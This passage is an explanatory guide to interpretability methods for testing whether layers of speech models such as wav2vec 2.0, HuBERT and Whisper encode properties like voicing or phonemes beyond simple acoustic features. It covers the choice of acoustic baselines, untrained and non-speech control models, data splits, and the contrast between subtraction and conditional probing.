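# How to find where audio and speech models compute more than simple acoustic features

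## What speech models compute and what "beyond acoustics" means

A speech model is a neural network that turns a sound recording into a useful output, such as a transcript, a label for the speaker's emotion, or a set of numbers that other programs can use. The recording passes through a stack of processing stages, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every short slice of sound. Researchers can use these lists to predict which consonant or word the speaker produced, and even who was speaking. Pasad (2025) observes in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* that such models have almost entirely replaced the hand-designed sound features that speech technology relied on for decades.

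However, loudness and frequency content alone predict many of the same things. A researcher who finds information about consonants in a network therefore has to ask whether the network computed it or whether simple properties of the sound already distinguished the consonants. Neuroscientists face the same question about the brain, where one study of recordings drew attention to simple acoustic explanations.

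### From waveform to acoustic features

A microphone records air pressure. At 16,000 measurements a second, the rate most speech models expect, a half-second recording of the word "bat" becomes a list of 8,000 numbers called the waveform. The waveform contains the whole recording but is awkward to work with, because if the same person says "bat" twice, the two lists will hardly match number by number.

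The usual remedy is a log-mel spectrogram. A program cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, measures each frame's energy in several frequency bands, and takes the logarithm of each measurement. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the speech recogniser Whisper, uses 80 bands and 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. At those settings, "bat" becomes a grid with about 50 columns, one per frame, and 80 rows, one per band.

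Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, compress each column further. The program describes the column's shape as a sum of cosine curves, from broad to fine, and keeps only the weights of the broad ones, usually one or two dozen. Those weights capture the overall tilt and main bumps of the spectrum, which depend on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat. They leave out most of the fine ripple that comes from pitch. Neither calculation involves training.

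The words "bat" and "pat" both begin with the lips closing and opening, but voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, starts earlier in "bat". A phone is a speech sound as produced, written in square brackets, such as [b] or [p]. A phoneme is a category of sounds that a language uses to tell words apart, written between slashes. English treats /b/ and /p/ as different phonemes because swapping them gives a different word. The "p" of "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" of "spin" does not, so they are two phones, but English speakers treat them as one phoneme, /p/, and swapping them only makes the accent sound odd.

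The acoustic evidence for a consonant is spread over time. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, give the example of the "p" in "apply", which leaves traces in the end of the preceding vowel, in the burst as the lips open, in the noise after the burst and in the "l" that follows. A single frame captures only some of this evidence, and a frame from the middle of the lip closure may be almost silent, whichever consonant it belongs to.

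### Through the network

wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained on unlabelled speech, starts from the raw waveform and has two parts. The lower part consists of seven convolutional stages. Each stage slides a set of small filters along the signal, combines neighbouring values, and passes on fewer time points than it received. The steps multiply to 320 samples, so one frame comes out every 20 milliseconds, and each frame depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound. "Bat" leaves this part as about 24 frames of 512 numbers each. Apart from an overall rescaling of the recording, nothing outside those 25 milliseconds has affected a frame yet, so the convolutional part is a close relative of the spectrogram, with learned filters in place of fixed bands.

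The upper part is a transformer, a stack of 12 blocks in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. For every frame, each block computes a weighted average over all the frames in the recording, with weights that depend on the frames' contents, and mixes the result into that frame's own numbers. So from the first block on, the numbers for the "b" can depend on the vowel after it or on a word two seconds away.

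A layer is one processing stage of the network, and a unit is one of the numbers it outputs for each frame. Each layer has 768 units in the smaller wav2vec 2.0 transformer and 1,024 in the larger. A representation is the full pattern of unit values at a layer for a given sound. For "bat", a layer of the smaller transformer outputs 24 frames of 768 units, or 18,432 numbers, more than twice as many as the waveform had.

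Training uses no transcripts. Baevski and colleagues hide about 49% of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and train the network to pick out a compressed version of each hidden frame from among 100 wrong candidates. The wrong candidates come from other hidden frames of the same recording, so the speaker's voice and the microphone do little to identify the right one. A hidden stretch is longer than most phones, and the network has to predict it from the surrounding audio, which is a reason to expect something more abstract than a spectrogram in the upper layers, although the training objective doesn't use phonemes. HuBERT and WavLM, two models with the same general layout, learn instead to predict a cluster label for each hidden frame. HuBERT's first labels come from clustering MFCCs, so its initial training targets are derived from a simple acoustic feature.

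Whisper differs in both its input and its output. It takes the log-mel spectrogram described above in 30-second segments. Two convolutional layers reduce this to one frame every 20 milliseconds, a transformer encoder processes the frames, and a second transformer, the decoder, generates text. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts, so training rewards whatever helps get the words right.

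A wav2vec 2.0 layer might outperform a log-mel spectrogram merely because it kept fine detail of the waveform that the spectrogram discards. Whisper receives only the spectrogram, so if one of its layers makes a property easier to predict than the full spectrogram does, computation inside the network must be the reason.

### Why a layer cannot add information

The numbers at a layer are a fixed function of the recording, so they cannot contain any information about the sound that the recording lacks.

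Information theory states this exactly. Let X be the waveform, T a property of interest (say, whether the first consonant is voiced) and f(X) the representation at some layer. The mutual information between T and X is

I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X),

where H(T) measures the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | X) the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The data-processing inequality then says that

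I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

for every function f. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew an uncomfortable conclusion from it. They considered BERT, a network that processes text, and assumed that no two sentences give identical representations. In that case one could in principle run the network backwards and recover the sentence, so the two sides of the inequality are equal: BERT's output holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. On this measure, they argue, a perfect predictor would only ever teach us about language and never about the network.

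The argument is sound, but it describes an ideal that no experiment reaches, as Pimentel and colleagues' own results illustrate. They trained small networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT and once from fastText, which in their setup gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory BERT cannot do worse than fastText, but it did in six of the eleven languages. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right functions from a finite set of examples, and they recommend that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead of information.

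Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the same point with an encrypted document. The encrypted and the readable version carry the same information about the document's topic, yet only one of them is any use to a person without the key. Decryption does work, and the work is what we care about. To measure it they use a quantity called usable information, which restricts the predictor to a chosen family of functions V, for instance all linear ones. For a representation R,

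I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest average prediction error (measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that any function in V can reach from R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information again. If V is limited, processing can increase it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gets to a similar place by limiting the observer's knowledge instead: for an observer who has to learn from a finite amount of data, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. The price in either case is that the answer now depends on the choice of probe, the small model that researchers train to do the predicting.

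A layer cannot contain information that was absent from the sound, but it can go "beyond simple acoustics" by making a property easy to read that was hard to read from simple features. It can also combine context. The representation of one frame depends on the whole recording, so it may well hold more information than that frame's own 25 milliseconds of sound. This does not violate the inequality, because the extra information comes from elsewhere in the same waveform.

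Choi and colleagues give an example of both with [b] and [p]. [d] and [t] also differ in voicing, so if a model represents voicing as a consistent direction, subtracting [t] from [d] and adding the result to [p] should give [b]. They tested 236 such groups of four phones on TIMIT, a corpus of English speech with hand-marked phone boundaries. An analogy succeeded if the calculated vector resembled real examples of [b] more closely than an arbitrary other phone did, though less closely than another real [b]. The analogies succeeded in 0% of cases with log-mel spectrograms and 19% with MFCCs, compared with 61% for the best layer of wav2vec 2.0, 92% for WavLM and 94% for HuBERT.

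That result is probably decisive for the two best models on English, but the MFCC score changes a lot with a small change in procedure. The 19% comes from computing features over the whole utterance and then averaging the frames that belong to each phone. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the audio first, MFCCs rose to 67%, above wav2vec 2.0 at 61%. On a second corpus, of 95 other languages, the same change took MFCCs to 50%, above wav2vec 2.0 at 39% and HuBERT at 45%, with only WavLM (93%) clearly ahead. They suspect that the gain comes from normalising loudness phone by phone, and they note that the margins are thin because all MFCC vectors lie so close together. The speech models did worse when the phones were cut out first, which fits the idea that they use neighbouring sounds.

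### Decodable, beyond a baseline, or used

A sentence like "this layer encodes voicing" can make any of three claims, and papers often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that voicing can be decoded from the layer. The evidence is a probe that predicts voicing from the layer's representation better than chance, on recordings it wasn't trained on. This is almost no evidence of what the network computed, because voiced consonants have extra energy at low frequencies, and a probe could pick that up from a spectrogram.

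A stronger claim is that the layer represents voicing beyond an acoustic baseline, which is a stated set of simple features. Testing this requires comparing the layer with the baseline, but comparing their separate scores is not always enough. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a representation could hold only the difficult cases that the baseline gets wrong, and so score worse than the baseline while still adding something new. They therefore give the probe both the baseline and the layer, and test whether adding the layer improves the prediction. One can also work in the opposite direction and try to predict the layer from named features of the sound and the text. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does this with acoustic, phonetic, lexical, syntactic and speaker features, and warns that the result depends on which features the researchers included. For the same reason, an experiment can show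 that a layer goes beyond a particular baseline, such as MFCCs averaged over a phone, but not that it goes beyond acoustics in general.

A further claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output would change if the property changed inside the network. Testing this requires intervening on the model by altering unit values as it runs and observing the output, because decoding alone can't establish it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activity into many features and removes some of them. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

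Audio models show the same gap. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines models that answer questions about a recording, and finds that prosody, the melody and stress of speech, is decodable at a late layer while the answers reflect only part of it. Pushing the representation from one prosodic class towards another shifted the answers. This shows that the later layers can respond to the signal, but not that they normally give it much weight. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case for emotion. When another emotion's values were swapped into the part of the representation that the model's output stage does not read directly, the scores of the possible answers changed, but the answer given rarely did.

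Choi and colleagues also added their voicing direction to WavLM's final layer and converted the result back into sound. The more of the direction they added, the earlier the voicing of a [b] started. This confirms that the direction corresponds to voicing, but they had trained the converter themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether WavLM relies on the direction for anything.

Philosophers have made some of these distinctions too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, under which a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper rejects the last condition. None of the criteria includes a baseline, which is a gap for audio. A model could base its answers on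 loudness, and an intervention would correctly show that it uses loudness, even though the model has computed nothing beyond a simple acoustic feature.

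## Choosing the acoustic baseline and the untrained control

The quickest way to find out whether a model's success comes down to loudness is to train a probe on loudness alone and see how well it does. Any simple acoustic feature can serve as a baseline, and what a layer's higher score means depends on which feature it was compared with. The comparison also needs to be fair to the baseline, and often it isn't. Even beating a strong baseline in a fair comparison doesn't show that a layer's advantage comes from training, because an untrained network with random weights can sometimes beat the same baseline.

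### Acoustic features, from loudness to eGeMAPS

The loudness envelope has one number per frame, the total energy of the sound. Vowels are usually louder than consonants, so the envelope alone roughly marks out the syllables. A log-mel spectrogram splits the same energy into frequency bands. A linear probe on a single frame of the spectrogram can only compute a fixed weighted sum of the bands, so a layer can outperform this baseline by combining the bands nonlinearly or by using neighbouring frames.

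Each MFCC frame describes the broad shape of the spectrum at a single moment. Researchers often add deltas, which measure how fast each coefficient is rising or falling across neighbouring frames, and double deltas, which measure how fast that rate is changing. This brings the total from 13 numbers per frame to 39. Deltas matter for pairs such as [b] and [p], which differ in when the voicing starts. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) nevertheless uses MFCCs without deltas as a baseline, and averages both the MFCCs and the model's layers over each phone. The averaging probably puts the MFCCs at a greater disadvantage because it discards the order of events within the phone. Plain MFCC frames have no other record of that order, whereas each frame of a transformer layer may already hold information about its neighbours.

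MFCCs are a fairly strong baseline, though. *Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor* (2025) concludes that convolutional layers need extensive pre-training to match them on vowels. That study treated each vowel as an isolated snapshot, which suits MFCCs.

Onset features measure only increases in energy. If E(t, b) is the energy in band b at frame t, the onset feature is

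o(t, b) = max(0, E(t, b) − E(t − 1, b)).

An onset feature is large where a sound starts and zero while the sound holds steady or fades. Many phonemes begin with a jump in energy, so a model that encodes only onsets can appear to encode phonemes. In brain recordings, onset features have predicted responses better than phoneme labels did.

Gabor filters, also called spectrotemporal modulation filters, are small striped patterns that a program slides across the spectrogram. A filter's output is high where the energy rises and falls at the filter's rate in time (say four times a second, about the pace of syllables) and at its spacing across frequency. Filters with tilted stripes detect sweeps, such as a spectral peak that rises in frequency from a consonant into a vowel. A bank of these filters needs no training and covers much of what a network's first learned filters could do, so it is probably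 about the strictest baseline that still counts as simple.

The extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS) summarizes a whole clip in 88 numbers. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) describes them as averages, spreads, slopes and similar statistics of pitch, loudness, formants (the resonance peaks of the vocal tract) and voice quality. Experts designed the set for studying emotion and other qualities of a voice, and it is still a common baseline for that work. It can show that a speaker's pitch varied a lot, but not which word it rose on.

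A layer that outperforms eGeMAPS may still encode eGeMAPS features. *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (2026) reports that these features correlate strongly with the representations of self-supervised models, but much less strongly with the final scores of a classifier built on them.

The table assumes a linear probe throughout.

| Baseline | Numbers | Beating it rules out | Beating it leaves open |
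|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness envelope | 1 per frame | That loud versus quiet is enough | Any use of the spectrum |
| Log-mel spectrogram | Often 80 per frame | That a weighted sum of band energies in the frame is enough | Non-linear combinations of bands; neighbouring frames |
| MFCCs | 12 to 20 per frame | That the broad spectral shape of the frame is enough | Pitch; any change over time |
| MFCCs with deltas | 39 per frame | That the shape and its movement nearby are enough | Pitch; patterns longer than the deltas span |
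| Onset features | 1 per band per frame | That sudden rises in energy are enough | Steady sounds, such as the middle of a vowel |
| Gabor filters | Hundreds or more per frame | That ripples within the filters' range are enough | Slower or finer patterns; non-linear combinations |
| eGeMAPS | 88 per clip | That overall pitch, loudness and voice quality are enough | Anything that depends on order within the clip |

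### How a baseline ends up too weak

The most common handicap for an acoustic baseline is probably its short time span. A log-mel frame covers about 25 milliseconds, while a transformer layer can draw on the whole recording. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) measured how much of the recording HuBERT uses. They removed everything outside a window around a frame, then checked how much the layer's output for that frame changed and whether a phone probe's prediction changed. They estimated that the useful context extends about two seconds on either side. Comparing such a layer with a single log-mel frame therefore mostly tests whether context helps.

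The same authors trained a six-layer transformer to label phones from mel frames, with the surrounding frames available. It made errors on 12.4% of the test material, compared with 11.9% for a linear probe on HuBERT. Nearly everything HuBERT offers for this task was therefore available from mel frames in context. (The six-layer network is far too complicated to count as a simple acoustic baseline. It shows what the features could yield, which a probe on a single frame badly understates.)

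The usual remedy is to stack frames. With 80 bands and a frame every 10 milliseconds, a window of 100 milliseconds on either side holds 21 frames, or 1,680 numbers. Two seconds on either side would give 32,080, too many for most probes, so a researcher has to average the distant frames into coarser slices or compress the whole stack. Another option is to shorten the model's input to match the baseline's window. But a model trained on long recordings may do badly on a 200-millisecond snippet because it never trained on anything like it, so a lower score may not be due to the lost context.

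Feature settings can also weaken the acoustic baseline. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context* uses windows of 2,048 samples, the default in the audio library librosa. At 16,000 samples a second, each window lasts 128 milliseconds, longer than many consonants. Choi and colleagues also kept librosa's defaults in the [b] and [p] analogy experiment, so the log-mel spectrogram may have scored poorly there partly because the long windows blurred short sounds.

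The acoustic baseline is also at a disadvantage when it has fewer numbers than the model's features. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) compares the 88 eGeMAPS numbers with 1,536 from the smaller wav2vec 2.0, the mean and standard deviation of every unit in its last layer. With D inputs and a constant, a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of D + 1 examples, barring coincidences in the data. Testing on new recordings reveals memorisation, but having more inputs still makes it more likely that some weighted sum happens to track the property.

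A researcher can compress the layer to the size of the baseline with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the representation varies most. This can understate what the layer encodes, because a property may lie along a direction with little variation. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on Dutch grouped Dutch phones better than other models did when they used directions chosen to separate phones. The advantage was less clear when they used PCA. Alternatively, a researcher can enlarge the baseline by computing random non-linear combinations of its features until it has as many numbers as the layer. If the enlarged baseline performs as well as the layer, the layer's advantage was due to its size.

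Finally, researchers can neglect to tune the probe separately for each representation. Probes usually carry a penalty on large weights to stop them fitting noise, and the best penalty strength for 80 inputs is rarely the best for 768. Choosing the strength on the layer and reusing it on the baseline therefore favours the layer. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026) avoids this by tuning the penalty for every representation, with no speaker in both the tuning and the checking data. It then repeats each measurement with a small neural network, in case the linear probe was too limited to use the information in the representation.

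Their task was to detect whether a speaker in a phone call had finished a turn. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen end-of-turn frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other frame, so guessing gives 0.5. Log-mel features alone reached 0.685. Adding 41 hand-built features, such as the slope of the pitch over half a second and the time since the last pause, raised this to about 0.78. The first stage of a speech recogniser's encoder reached 0.874 on its own, beating both. But a layer at 0.77 would also have beaten log-mel alone, even if it computed nothing beyond what the hand-built features capture.

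Sharon and colleagues also shifted the hand-built features in time within each recording, so that they no longer lined up with the end of the turn. This shift preserves a speaker's average pitch and any gain that comes from recognising the speaker. On log-mel, almost none of the gain remained after the shift. At the encoder's first stage, half of the gain remained, but it was only 0.014 before the shift.

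### Random weights and non-speech training

To show that training was necessary, one has to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model, because no acoustic feature can test this, however rich. A network with random weights still mixes frequency bands, combines neighbouring frames and spreads the result over hundreds of units, some of which may track phonemes by chance.

*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) pointed out that several earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks had no untrained control. It compared three trained networks with random-weight versions of the same designs. One was a transformer trained to recognise speech. The other two were recurrent networks, which process frames in order and combine each frame with information retained from earlier ones. One of these was trained to match pictures with spoken captions and the other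 to recognise speech.

They measured phonemes with a linear probe and with representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA takes pairs of sounds, computes how similar their representations are and how similar their phonemes are, and correlates the two. They applied both methods to single frames and to whole utterances. For utterances they pooled the frames into one vector, by plain averaging or with learned weights, and defined the similarity of two phoneme transcriptions a and b as

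sim(a, b) = 1 − (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer one).

"Bat" and "pat" differ in one phoneme out of three, so they score 0.67.

On single frames, the probe found phonemes nearly as well in the untrained picture-matching network as in the trained one, at every layer, and it did better at deeper layers of the untrained recurrent networks. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to random mixing over time, which gives the probe useful context without any training. RSA on single frames gave low correlations whether or not the network was trained. On whole utterances, both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks. The researchers conclude that studies should always report an untrained baseline and shouldn't rely on one method. They recommend utterance-level analysis as a complement to single-frame analysis because its results were more consistent. But they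 note that the activations of random recurrent networks average out to nearly zero over an utterance, which erases their information, so part of the separation may come from the averaging.

The untrained transformer didn't improve with depth. The paper suggests that random weights blend all time points together from the first layer, leaving something close to noise. This may not hold for transformers in general. Meng and colleagues found that the output of another untrained transformer depended mainly on the input frame at the same position, and that training widened the context. A trained layer can therefore beat its random copy just because it uses more context, so an acoustic baseline with a matched time window is still needed.

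Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, added a network trained on sounds other than speech. They studied aspiration, the puff of air that English /p/ has in "peak" but not in "speak", where the consonant sounds much like the "b" of "beak". These three consonants allow two tests: a phonetic probe has to separate the "p" of "peak" from the other two, while a phonemic probe has to separate the "b" of "beak". A probe could pass the phonemic test by detecting the "s", so the researchers added a class of other sounds that follow an "s" and precede a vowel, and required the probe to tell all three classes apart. They did the same for "t" and "d" and for "k" and "g", using one speaker's recordings of 26,793 words and 9,592 made-up words.

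One study ran the probes on HuBERT trained on speech, HuBERT trained on non-speech recordings from the AudioSet collection, HuBERT with random weights, and an 80-band log-mel spectrogram. When the probes could use every unit, both trained networks scored nearly perfectly in the transformer layers, so the test couldn't distinguish the effects of training on speech from those of training on other sounds. The random network did better than chance in those layers but much worse than the trained networks. It scored highly in the early convolutional layers.

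To make the test harder, Martin and colleagues compressed each network's layers with PCA and chose the number of components d with tasks unrelated to aspiration. A suitable representation should tell consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones (scores P₁ and P₂). It shouldn't reveal whether the phone four places earlier or later was a consonant or a vowel (N₁ and N₂). They picked the d that gave the highest value of

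S(d) = P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂,

summed over layers. This was 16 for the speech-trained and random networks, 8 for the non-speech network and 80 for log-mel, which therefore kept all its bands.

After compression, the speech-trained network did better than the other two. Its second-to-last convolutional layer matched log-mel on aspiration. Its last convolutional layer also separated consonants from vowels and stressed from unstressed vowels, which log-mel did poorly. The random network could make these coarse distinctions at the same depth, so they come at least partly from the architecture. A comparison with log-mel alone would have made them look like a result of training.

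The finding that training on speech matters seems fairly solid, but the phonemic result is less certain. The random and non-speech networks did better on the phonemic test than on the phonetic one. The authors expected the reverse, and they suspect that their one speaker timed the "b" of "beak" and the "p" of "speak" differently. It is also odd that log-mel did poorly on consonants versus vowels, because the two differ so much in energy. The probe may not have extracted all the relevant information in the spectrogram.

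A random network is only one draw of the weights, and another draw can score differently. The best figures on this come from models of brain-wave recordings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that the scores of two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Beating one random copy by 0.03 is therefore very weak evidence that training helped, and using several random copies with different seeds is an easy precaution.

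Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, used barely trained networks instead, saving copies of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from 100 training steps onward. They scored the probes by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. After 100 steps, probes on the best layers found the boundaries between phones with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, and full training raised this only to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. The F1 for identifying which of 38 phonemes a frame belonged to rose from 0.18 to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. A respectable score for phoneme identity is therefore much stronger evidence of the effect of training than a respectable score for boundaries.

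Besides an untrained model, studies now use models trained on non-speech audio or other languages as controls. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on French, English, Mandarin and non-speech scenes with an untrained one. In 2025, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used Dutch recordings to test models trained on Dutch, English, 23 European languages and non-speech audio. After the same extra training on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch, the Dutch model got 10.4% of words wrong on read speech, the multilingual one 12.7%, the English one 21.5% and the non-speech one 43.5%. The English model also represented Dutch words better than the non-speech model did. The researchers doubt that it recognised Dutch word forms, and think it captured acoustic differences between words more accurately. To show that a layer represents something specific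 to Dutch, the Dutch model therefore has to outperform a model trained on another language.

That margin can be small. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) examined wav2vec 2.0 models trained on four languages and found that matching the training language to the test language gave only a modest advantage on phones and tones, in the later layers.

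The non-speech model is a surprisingly strong baseline for grammar. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, in six models trained on Dutch. On most of them, a wav2vec 2.0 model overtook its non-speech counterpart after about 10,000 training steps, but it needed about 25,000 for parts of speech and about 50,000 for syntactic links between words. Even after 100,000 steps, the sixth transformer layer of a first-round HuBERT model did no better than the non-speech model on either of these. One likely reason is that adjacent words are often grammatically linked, so a network can get much of the syntax score just by representing which words are adjacent. The links recovered from the non-speech model matched word order better than they matched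 the grammar.

### Name the rival explanation first

No baseline in the table suits every claim. It works better to write down the most boring explanation that would produce the same result, and then choose the baseline that represents it, than to start from the list of available controls.

If a layer predicts whether a consonant is voiced, it may only be encoding the timing of low-frequency energy, so the baseline should be a log-mel spectrogram stacked over the consonant and its surroundings. The loudness envelope would be too easy to beat, and eGeMAPS would miss the timing because it summarises whole clips. If a layer predicts anger, it may only be encoding how loud and high the voice is, so eGeMAPS is a sensible baseline. If the claim is that training produced the result, the alternative explanation is that the architecture alone produced it, which only randomly initialised copies of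 the model can test.

Some claims need a phoneme baseline rather than an acoustic one. When a probe can identify words from a layer, beating a spectrogram proves little, because the layer may represent only phonemes, which the probe then combines. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) tests this by first removing from each layer what phonemes can predict, and then what runs of three phonemes can predict. After the first step, a linear probe still identified words with somewhat over 90% accuracy at the best layers, 9 and 10 in HuBERT and 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0. The second step lowered accuracy substantially in the other layers and gave mixed results in these four. The evidence that the models represent words as more than strings of phonemes therefore comes from a narrow band of layers in the middle and upper part of each network.

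## Scoring a decoding probe against the baseline

One way to measure what a layer adds is to train one probe on the baseline and another on the layer, then subtract the baseline score from the layer score. This difference can miss information that the layer adds, and it can include gains from computation done by the probe rather than the layer. Even when neither problem occurs, a difference of, say, 0.10 is hard to judge without knowing how much improvement the recordings allowed.

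### Running the comparison

Suppose the property T is whether a consonant is voiced. The researcher needs recordings with time-aligned labels, a baseline B (such as a log-mel spectrogram stacked over the consonant and its surroundings), and the layer's output R for the same stretch of sound.

The training and test sets need different speakers and different words. Neighbouring frames overlap, so randomly assigning frames to the two sets would give most test frames a near-copy in the training set. Keeping all of a speaker's frames in one set prevents this, and it also stops the probe from benefiting from voices it was trained on. If the sets share words, a probe trained on fifty examples of "bat" can learn to recognise the word and associate it with a voiced first consonant, so a layer could score well on voicing because it represents words.

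Splitting by speaker and word together leaves many recordings unused. If every speaker says every word, and 80% of the speakers and 80% of the words go into training, the training set contains 64% of the recordings and the test set 4%. The researcher has to leave out the other 32%, which pair a training speaker with a test word or the reverse. Some properties can't be tested with a word split. A probe for word identity, for example, has to see each word during training, so only the speakers can be new.

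The researcher then trains three probes: one on B, one on R, and one on B and R together. Every input is scaled to the same mean and spread so that the penalty on large weights doesn't favour features with larger values. The researcher sets aside some of the training data, again from separate speakers, to choose the penalty strength for each probe, and then scores the probes once on the test set. To estimate the margin of error, it is better to resample whole speakers than single frames, because frames from the same speaker are far from independent.

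For categories such as voiced and voiceless, the score can be accuracy or the average log-probability the probe gives to the right answer. For a continuous property, such as how strongly a syllable is stressed, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variation that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

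### Subtraction and conditional probing

The common way to use these scores is

Perf(R) − Perf(B),

where Perf is the test score of a probe on that input. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. Their alternative, conditional probing, is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The brackets mean that the probe receives two lists of numbers side by side. In the second term, zeros replace the layer's numbers, so both probes have the same number of inputs.

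Usable information makes the difference between the two exact. As before, H_V(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains for the best decoder in the family V once it has seen R, measured here in bits. If the score is the average log-probability, then the two methods estimate

subtraction = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R)

conditional probing = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

The first terms are identical, so the conditional result exceeds the subtraction by

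H_V(T | R) − H_V(T | B, R) = I_V(B → T | R).

The results of conditional probing and subtraction differ by the information that the baseline would add to the layer, which is information the layer no longer makes available. Subtraction lowers the layer's score by this amount, and conditional probing doesn't. The amount can't be negative as long as the decoders can ignore an input, which a linear probe does by giving it zero weight. So with unlimited data, conditional probing never gives a smaller result than subtraction, and the two agree only when the baseline has nothing to add to the layer.

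A constructed case shows how large the gap can be. Let T be [b], [p], [d] or [t], with each consonant equally common. Suppose the baseline reveals only whether the consonant is voiced, while the layer reveals only whether it is made with the lips ([b], [p]) or the tongue ([d], [t]).

| Probe input | Uncertainty left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 25% |
| Baseline | 1 bit | 50% |
| Layer | 1 bit | 50% |
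| Both | 0 bits | 100% |

Subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as if the layer added nothing to the baseline. Conditional probing gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information the baseline lacked. The numbers are artificial, but a trained speech layer could easily behave somewhat like this, because it can discard acoustic detail that doesn't help with its training objective.

Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in ELMo, a text network with one layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that use context. With the word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech for the first context layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent gap between the layers therefore arose because the second had lost information that the word alone reveals. In RoBERTa, a text network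 with twelve context layers, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditional probing found that the part missing from the word vectors persisted much deeper. The change of method made little difference for named entities and sentiment.

One of their results breaks the rule derived above. For sentiment in ELMo's first context layer, subtraction gave 0.18 bits and conditional probing gave 0.17, which would be impossible with ideal probes. Errors of about 0.01 bits are therefore probably normal in such measurements, and a conditional gain of that size isn't convincing evidence that a layer adds to the baseline.

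When labelled data is limited, as it often is in speech experiments, adding a layer's 768 units to a small baseline can lower the test score because the probe fits noise. The layer's output from a different moment in the recording is a stricter placeholder than zeros, which don't show how much overfitting lowers the score. It has the right statistics but doesn't match the consonant being decoded.

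Some researchers remove the baseline from the layer instead of adding it to the probe. They fit a regression that predicts the layer from the baseline, subtract the prediction, and probe what is left. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* does this with phoneme labels. After the subtraction, a phoneme probe should do no better than always guessing the most common phoneme, which is right 11.6% of the time. The probe still scored 27% to 29% in most transformer layers. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, the subtraction raised its accuracy from 46% to 78%, or to 100% when the units were not scaled first. The paper suggests that the spread of the values may differ between phonemes, so a probe can identify a phoneme even after its average is removed. Another cause was that the regression left out words of a single phoneme. With those words included, accuracy fell below 16% in the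 first ten transformer layers of both models. Conditional probing avoids these problems because it doesn't change the layer.

### Which decoders count

Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two frequency bands is loud, and each band is loud half the time, independently of the other. A linear probe on the two energies gets no usable information about the property, because no weighted sum of them can be high in both cases where one band is loud and low in the cases where both or neither are. If a layer outputs the absolute difference between the energies, a linear probe on that layer is always right, so the layer adds a full bit beyond the baseline. But a probe with a hidden layer of just two units can compute the absolute difference from the baseline energies, so under that probe the same layer adds nothing.

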